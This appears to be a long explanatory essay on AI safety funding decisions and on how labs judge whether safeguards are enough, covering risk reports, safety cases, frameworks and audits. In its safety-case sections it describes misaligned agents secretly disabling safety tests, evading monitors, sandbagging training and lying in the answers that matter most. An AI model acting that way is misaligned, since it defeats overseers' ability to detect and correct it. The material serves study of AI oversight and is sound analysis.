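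*Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* describes giving away a budget on behalf of a larger funder. The regrantor looked for projects that other funders might have passed over, including some that philanthropic money has difficulty supporting, and left some exciting projects to funders who could evaluate them more easily. Both practices make sense for a small funder that knows why other funders declined a project.

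Sometimes several funders want the same project. Suppose it costs $1 million and is worth 5 units, and two funders have $1 million each. The first funder's best alternative is worth 3 units and the second's is worth 1. If the first funder pays for the shared project, the two grants are worth 6 units in total. If the second pays, they are worth 8. If each leaves the project to the other, they are worth only 4. The first funder should therefore leave the project to the second, even though it looks like the best use of money to both, and make sure the second knows it is doing so.

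When funders disagree about the value of each other's alternatives, each has a reason to hold back and hope somebody else pays. The regrantor calls this "funder-chicken". Stein-Perlman thinks funders should understand the effect but considers it uncooperative to always try to be the donor of last resort. He has no general rule for sharing costs, but says it is often clear whose niche a project falls into.

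The same issue arises for whole areas. All three technical programs described above support research on AI control, and AI companies also do this research themselves. If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, another $1 million adds about a fifth as much to an area that already gets $50 million a year as to one that gets $10 million. A small foundation that agrees with the large funders' priorities may therefore do more good by supporting something lower on their lists. Likewise, the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants make other donors' money less valuable when spent on the defenses the foundation pays for, but may make it more valuable when spent on helping people use those defenses.

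A coalition such as the Alignment Project can prevent accidental duplication because its partners see the same applications. But one mistaken rejection at the first stage may end a team's chance of funding from any of them.

### The dispute over scoring rubrics

In June 2025, Jason Green-Lowe published an essay criticizing how AI safety funders make these choices. It appeared on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He had led the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws and had just closed for lack of money. All five large funders he criticized had declined to support it, so he had a grievance, but also firsthand knowledge of how they explain their decisions.

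Green-Lowe had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Judges used written rubrics that set the points available for each result, such as up to 8 for providing as many apartments as promised. Applicants could largely predict their scores, which were public. According to Green-Lowe, none of the five AI safety funders used anything similar for most governance grants. Their rejections contained no scores, and some gave no reasons. He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had published criteria for such grants, including the applicant's theory of change and track record, but it gave them no weights and said it judged applications "holistically".

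He also argued that these funders can't learn much from experience. Someone who pays for malaria prevention can see whether malaria declines. A funder of AI governance research can count papers and citations, but these are poorly related to the chance of a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would come too late for funders to learn from it and make better grants. He expects grantmakers who lack good feedback to favor whatever feels familiar, which in his view is academic research over lobbying.

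One grantmaker feared that advocacy groups would exploit a published target, for instance by scheduling hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund has formal criteria, and said that his fund deliberately employs people with different principles. Another grantmaker once suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later concluded that such estimates are too difficult and that grantmakers mostly have to rely on qualitative judgment.

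Green-Lowe disproved the claim about other funds by pointing to several foundations that publish rubrics. To stop groups from exploiting targets, he would score the quality of meetings and let grantmakers overrule the total score if they wrote down why. This answers the fear of pointless meetings well, but it is less convincing on the difficulty of estimating effects, because a precise score for the wrong quantity could make a funder overconfident.

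The complaint about missing criteria applies only partly to technical grants. Open Philanthropy wrote conditions for each research area in its 2025 call, and the Alignment Project has published criteria and an expert panel. But neither published a weight for each criterion, so an applicant couldn't tell how much novelty would compensate for a less experienced team. The complaint about feedback applies more strongly, because whether a monitor will prevent a catastrophe is as hard to observe as the effect of a policy paper. A funder can, however, learn within months whether the monitor catches more attacks in a test, which is better feedback than a policy group usually gets.

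Funders have some longer-term evidence. Coefficient Giving first funded MATS in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, when the program was a side project by some students. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 percent of its former trainees work full-time in AI safety and security. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says that grants in this field are often hard to judge but that much of the field's most influential work depended on them. Such cases show that early grants can build a field, but not how many similar grants failed or how much the successes lowered the risk.

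A rubric for technical grants could avoid some of the hardest estimates by comparing projects that address the same early threat. The chance of surviving superintelligence later was the most uncertain input in the earlier example of the monitoring team. Two projects that address the same threat share that input and the chance of the threat itself, so neither affects their ranking. The ranking depends only on three inputs that evaluators can score: the fraction of risk removed, the chance of adoption and the chance that nobody else would do the work.

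When a funder compares, say, AI control with lobbying for a new law, the inputs to the two estimates don't cancel out. Stein-Perlman puts numbers on such comparisons whenever he can and says this works well for his small team, whose members can resolve their disagreements. He thinks most people shouldn't copy this method, because their rough estimates are "often terrible, much worse than mere intuition". He suggests they instead compare new projects with a few familiar ones whose value they have already thought about carefully.

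### More money than people to judge it

Better procedures take staff time, which funders say they lack. A grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate AI safety grants. The grantmaker also expected these grants to exceed $1 billion in 2026, which would be at least $17 million to $33 million per investigator. The head count came from 20 minutes' work, but even if the true number is twice as high, each investigator would be responsible for at least $8 million to $17 million.

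Coefficient Giving expected to make around $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from its main donor. When it advertised for staff that May, it wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if it hired one fewer grantmaker, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A former grantmaker had regularly seen plausibly good enough proposals rejected or long delayed because nobody had time to evaluate them. An employer has a reason to emphasize a staff shortage when recruiting, but Coefficient Giving also closed its open call for governance proposals to free up staff, which is stronger evidence of a shortage.

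One commenter, who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted the explanation. The fund hires people for a month or two to give millions of dollars to organizations that seem good and short of money. The commenter could immediately name five organizations that could each make good use of another $10 million. The commenter argued that either this way of giving works and Coefficient Giving could do it too, or it does harm and the fund should stop.

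A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that an organization may still want money because it is looking for other donors so as not to depend on one, its next project falls below the funder's bar, its needs have grown since its last grant, or it is waiting for a review. Only the last two clearly result from a shortage of staff. The grantmaker added that new employees would mostly do "active" grantmaking, which means identifying a gap, designing a project to fill it and finding someone to lead it. That takes much more time per dollar than answering applications.

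Active grantmaking can still be the better use of an evaluator's time. Suppose an active grant takes 200 hours and moves $1 million to a project worth ten times the bar, while an ordinary application takes 20 hours and moves $1 million to a project worth 1.5 times the bar. Compared with spending the same money at the bar, the active grant gains $45,000 an hour and the ordinary one $25,000. If the new project were worth only five times the bar, the active grant would gain $20,000 an hour, and the evaluator would have done better to read applications. Active grantmaking is also the most likely source of projects like Team D's, since engineers rarely apply for money to make a cheaper version of something that doesn't exist yet.

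Hiring more evaluators is slow because somebody has to assess their judgment first. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that few qualified people want to do the job full-time, so the fund may spend as long assessing a candidate as another employer would and get only a quarter of a full-time employee's work. Green-Lowe asked whether experienced grantmakers from other fields could do the full-time work and consult part-time technical advisers. Even with little knowledge of AI, these grantmakers could check budgets and milestones and run a fair competition. They would still need a specialist to decide whether a second lie detector would fail in the same way as the first, and to notice that nobody has proposed making either one affordable.

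## How laboratories choose, and when partial protection must be enough

A funder spends money on safeguards and can decline any project it has doubts about. For a laboratory, safeguards slow research and make products less useful. The laboratory also has to decide by a certain date whether to train or release a particular system, so research that would settle the question three years later doesn't help it decide.

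Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models' weights (the numbers that make up a model) and to improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

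The company will now wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026). He would therefore accept a wait four to six times as long if his competitors had to wait too. What a laboratory treats as enough depends largely on what it expects other laboratories to do.

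### Plans for different amounts of support

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the control researcher Ryan Greenblatt starts from how much support safety work will have. He describes four plans and a fifth case with almost no safety effort.

| Plan | Who supports safety work | Time available | What the work looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety research during slow, controlled progress |
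| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Fast, possibly clumsy work before handing research over to AIs |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | Getting research out of AIs with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Trying to increase political will |

Greenblatt estimates a 7 percent risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. If these guesses are roughly right, the amount of support matters more than almost any single technique.

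He still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. This can make sense, since research designed for one plan may be useless under another. Suppose Plan A has a 5 percent chance and Plan D a 45 percent chance. A ten-year research program that cut risk by 3 percentage points under Plan A would be worth 0.15 points in expectation. A monitor that needed few resources and cut risk by 3 points under Plan D would be worth 1.35 points, nine times as much.

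A laboratory can use the same reasoning to work out which agendas it can use. The long sequential research that Soares describes needs something like Plan A. A company with a few months' lead has to choose among methods that already work reasonably well, and a small team with little support needs methods that hardly slow anyone down. Anthropic's six-week delay is below Plan C's range, which starts at two months, though Amodei said the company would extend the delay if necessary.

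Buck Shlegeris has written that he spends most of his time on relatively cheap measures that AI companies could take with a low safety budget, and on getting them to raise that budget a little. Richard Ngo cited this as a sign that people had given up on the real problem.

Planning for a low budget could help keep it low. If a respected researcher publishes a list of safeguards that use 2 percent of a company's computing power, its managers may conclude that 2 percent is enough for safety. Researchers may also get used to the risk that remains. Shlegeris himself admitted after a 2023 talk that he had lost sight of how terrible a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI takeover is. His estimate used to be much higher, and he spent a lot of time arguing with people who were more pessimistic. Another participant in the discussion with Ngo thought people were too quick to dismiss a pause as unrealistic,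 because large political changes have often seemed impossible until they happened.

Cheap safety measures help even if a company's safety budget never grows, though they may also make the company less likely to adopt a large one. Suppose a company has a 30 percent chance of adopting a large safety budget. The risk of catastrophe is 20 percent with a large budget and 45 percent with a small one, for an average of 37.5 percent. If cheap measures lower the risk under a small budget to 40 percent, the average falls to 34 percent. The measures would do harm overall only if they cut the chance of a large budget from 30 percent to below 12.5 percent.

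Researchers can publish what they would do with 1, 10 and 50 percent of an AI company's resources, along with the risk they expect to remain in each case. A manager who chooses the 1 percent option then has to accept the risk estimate published with it.

### What a safety case contains

A laboratory that relies on partial protections needs a way to check whether they are sufficient together. A safety case does this in four steps. The next table gives a short safety case for the hypothetical monitor that watches coding agents.

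| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next six months, agents will not secretly disable the laboratory's safety tests |
| Argument | Disabling the tests takes three separate changes, the monitor checks each change, and the laboratory shuts the agents down after the first alarm |
| Evidence | Testers playing a misaligned agent got one change in five past the monitor |
| Unresolved doubts | One trick might work for all three changes, and real agents might hide their plans better than the testers did |

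If the monitor's mistakes are independent, an agent has a 0.8 percent chance of getting all three changes past it. If a trick that gets one change past the monitor works for the other two as well, the chance is 20 percent. The same evidence fits both figures, so the laboratory can't use the lower one until it has established that the mistakes are independent. It can also change the claim, for example by giving agents access to only one of the three places they would need to change.

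Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a much longer argument of this kind about misaligned AI. The most important of the company's eight claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. The company also argues that the misalignment it knows about does little expected harm, that severe misalignment it has missed is unlikely, and that it would probably catch and stop most attempts to do serious damage. It also claims to have considered the right threats.

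Many of these claims depend on the one about covert capabilities. Anthropic has not seen its models attempt catastrophic sabotage, but this is reassuring only if they couldn't have hidden it. The company lists this as a limitation, along with the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it thinks.

One part of the argument is that a model trying to do harm would probably make many attempts. Suppose half of a model's actions happen in places that Anthropic monitors, and the monitor catches 30 percent of the harmful actions there. Each attempt then has a 15 percent chance of being detected, and a model that tries 20 times has a 96 percent chance of being caught at least once. But a model that tries only once has an 85 percent chance of escaping notice, and a model that can tell which places are monitored may never be caught.

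Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice. He points out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one of the company's evaluations, and that it discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. He also objects that ruling out eight routes to disaster gives little evidence about routes nobody has listed. He thinks the evidence would be stronger if the eight had been held back as a test and the company's general precautions had turned out to cover them.

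He nevertheless agrees with most of the conclusions for current models, and with the overall rating. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report from that month, notes that Anthropic also raised its risk rating for ordinary chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage. A safety case that listed the classifier as evidence would have been wrong throughout that period, even if every test of the classifier was accurate.

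### When the conclusion is right and the evidence isn't enough

A laboratory can reach a correct conclusion with a weak safety case. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, agreed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it.

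Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49 percent.

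Five of the 16 initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds, although one never directly answered the question. METR saw no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but pointed out that following up only with employees whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher, for instance if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

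METR based its conclusion on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. A laboratory that has to decide before a release doesn't have the second kind of evidence. Anthropic had admitted in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

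### A stated path to sufficiency

The risk reports described so far concern existing models. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, is more ambitious. It sets out what a developer would have to show to trust an AI whose work people can no longer check directly. Its example is an AI research agent that could sabotage a company's research, perhaps by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate between two AIs and continues the training while the agent is in use.

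The argument needs four premises, and each still depends on unsolved research problems.

| Premise | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | It deliberately avoids trying better strategies, so training never rewards them |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | It wins with false arguments too complicated for its opponent to refute, or the human judges make predictable mistakes |
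| It stays about as honest while in use | It changes faster than continued training can correct it |
| The setting tolerates some errors | A few false answers are enough to cause a disaster |

The last premise lets the developer settle for less than perfect honesty, but the developer still has to show that the setting tolerates the worst errors the agent could choose. An agent that lies in 1 percent of 1,000 answers gives ten false ones. Ten random errors might waste a few weeks of research, but a scheming agent would lie in the ten answers that mattered most, such as whether its successor is safe.

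Buhl and colleagues claim that their argument could become compelling if researchers solved the open problems, not that they have shown any system to be safe. This conditional claim distinguishes a path to sufficiency from a theory of change that ends with "and this lowers the risk". A funder can see which premise a proposal would support, and a laboratory can see that progress on three premises doesn't yet justify relying on the fourth. Even a completed argument wouldn't cover every risk, since an agent that never sabotages research could still help a person who wants to misuse it.

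### What three companies treat as enough

Companies set their standards for acceptable risk in public frameworks. Anthropic's framework has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from 2023, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

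Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in early December, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that their systems won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet some of its industry recommendations but does not commit unconditionally to meeting them all. It reasons that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

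Three commitments depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

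A model is "highly capable" if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the overall rate of progress, so that a year brings the improvement that used to take two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear when the duties attached to a highly capable *model* begin.

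The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. At the "High" level, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before it deploys a system. At the "Critical" level, it must also have them during development. OpenAI may lower these requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

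Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, also starts from critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. It has extended these reviews to some large internal uses.

None of the three sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. "Strong argument", "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable" all require somebody to judge whether a particular case is good enough. Mowshowitz expects companies to act cautiously when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below a threshold, and to change or ignore the threshold when crossing it seems harmless. The second behavior worries him, because a commitment is supposed to hold even when the company decides it shouldn't apply. The wording changes so often that an evaluator should keep the version in force on the day of each decision.

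### How every company can pass while the risk grows

An absolute limit applies to the total risk, while a marginal test measures how much one company's release adds to the risk that others already cause. Suppose three companies are about to release similar models, and each will go ahead if its release adds no more than 2 percentage points to the risk. Most of the danger appears as soon as anyone releases such a model, because criminals need only one.

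| Generation of models | Risk if one company releases | Risk if all three do | What each adds, given the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 6% | 1 point |
| Second | 10% | 12% | 1 point |
| Third | 25% | 27% | 1 point |

Every company passes the test in every generation, while the total risk rises from 6 to 27 percent. In the last generation, the three companies' contributions add up to 3 percentage points, which leaves 24 that no company counts as its own. All 27 would disappear if nobody released a model. An absolute limit of 5 percent would have stopped all three in the first generation, though it would have allowed a single release.

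This can happen even if every company is honest. If the other two are going to release their models, a company that holds back lowers the risk by only 1 point and may lose money and influence. The marginal test correctly shows what that company can achieve alone, but not whether the total risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's policy includes some protection against confusing marginal risk with absolute risk. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is small. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on that contribution being small, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, both have to approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can approve it. The company also has to describe its competitors' safeguards, the benefits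 of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation.

These rules make the argument visible but don't limit the total risk. A more useful check is to ask what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and precautions. Anthropic made such a claim about automated research in its February report, and METR agreed. In the example above, each company would have to answer 27 percent.

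Conditional promises can also help, if companies can verify that others keep them. In June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a promise is weak if even one company refuses. If two of the three companies held back in the last generation, the risk would still be 25 percent.

### Who checks the judgment

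A company that profits from releasing a model shouldn't be the only judge of whether the release is safe. Under Anthropic's policy, at least one outside reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information readers need to assess the risk. The Trust can also request a review at other times. Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

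For METR's review, Anthropic provided unpublished evidence and answered METR's questions, and it planned to correct its account of the survey as a result. But Anthropic could also veto publication while the two organizations were trying out the process. It didn't veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to let a company remove only sensitive information. A reader who knows about the veto still can't tell how many critical reviews would have appeared without one.

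Timing also limited the review. METR began its official review in March 2026, after Opus 4.6 was in use, and sent Anthropic its finished versions in late April. By then the company had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report, and the company hopes to have reviews finished before its Board considers the report. Until reviews are finished that early, they can embarrass the company but come too late to inform the decision.

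Outside checks are about to become more common. Six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

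Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any American state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). At the current rate of progress, companies may release several generations of models before the first audit.

An audit can also check procedure without checking safety. Anthropic separately commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures, which explicitly leaves out whether the results were good. A company could pass such a review and still release a dangerous system. Anyone judging an audit should ask whether the auditor examines the safety case itself, sees the evidence before the decision, can publish its disagreements and can afford to lose the company as a client. Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside companies, with the kind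 of access employees have, could let them see the evidence in time. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but they will need protection from the pressures that employees face.

### Halting or proceeding

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing capabilities so that protection against the risks can keep up. That essay also mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which shows that delay can also harm people.

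Amodei thinks a careful company can also influence others. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after hearing this a few times, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, the benefit of a safeguard extends beyond the company that adopts it, though Amodei is not a neutral source.

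In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He regards even the best current safety standard as "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think raising others to it justifies a faster race. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without leading, though he thinks this works less well.

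The case for halting is strongest when a failure would be irreversible, as an AI takeover would be. A laboratory's safeguards may fail for reasons that none of its tests would reveal, and each successful release makes the next easier to approve. Requiring a laboratory to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it proceeds puts the burden of proof on the people who want to take the risk. The main objection is that a laboratory can halt only its own work.

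A simple model shows when that objection succeeds. Suppose a company has a 70 percent chance of building the first superintelligence, and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If its rival builds it first, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent.

| Choice | Chance the company is first | Its own risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 70% | 10% | 30% | 16% |
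| Delay six weeks | 65% | 8% | 30% | 15.7% |
| Halt alone until safe | 20% | 2% | 30% | 24.4% |
| Both halt until safe | Either | 2% | 2% | 2% |

On these invented numbers, halting alone is worse than proceeding, a short delay is slightly better than proceeding, and a joint halt is by far the best. The company should therefore use much of its influence to make a joint halt possible, even while it proceeds. Halting alone would be right if the company had more than a 50 percent chance of still being first afterward, which is the reasoning behind Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead.

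The case for proceeding depends heavily on the rival being more dangerous. If the rival's risk were below about 13 percent instead of 30, the company would do better to halt alone, even with only a 20 percent chance of finishing first. Every laboratory has reasons to think its competitors are less careful, and they can't all be right. An outside auditor who has seen several companies' safeguards could estimate the difference in risk much more credibly. The model also leaves out Mowshowitz's point that continuing to race may make rivals hurry.

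A laboratory can also limit how it uses a model to match the protection it has. It can give the model fewer permissions, use it only for work that people can check, or keep it away from research on its successors. Keeping a model inside the company is not enough, because Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to be greatest, for now, inside major AI companies. Anthropic's August report covers an internal model somewhat more capable than any it had released.

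Partial protection is easiest to defend when the laboratory would notice a failure in time, could reverse the damage and has agreed to stop if a failure occurs. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. An evaluator can ask him to name the evidence that would change his mind, such as a model that passed every audit and then deliberately sabotaged the training of its successor. The evaluator can also ask him to have someone outside the company decide whether that evidence has appeared.
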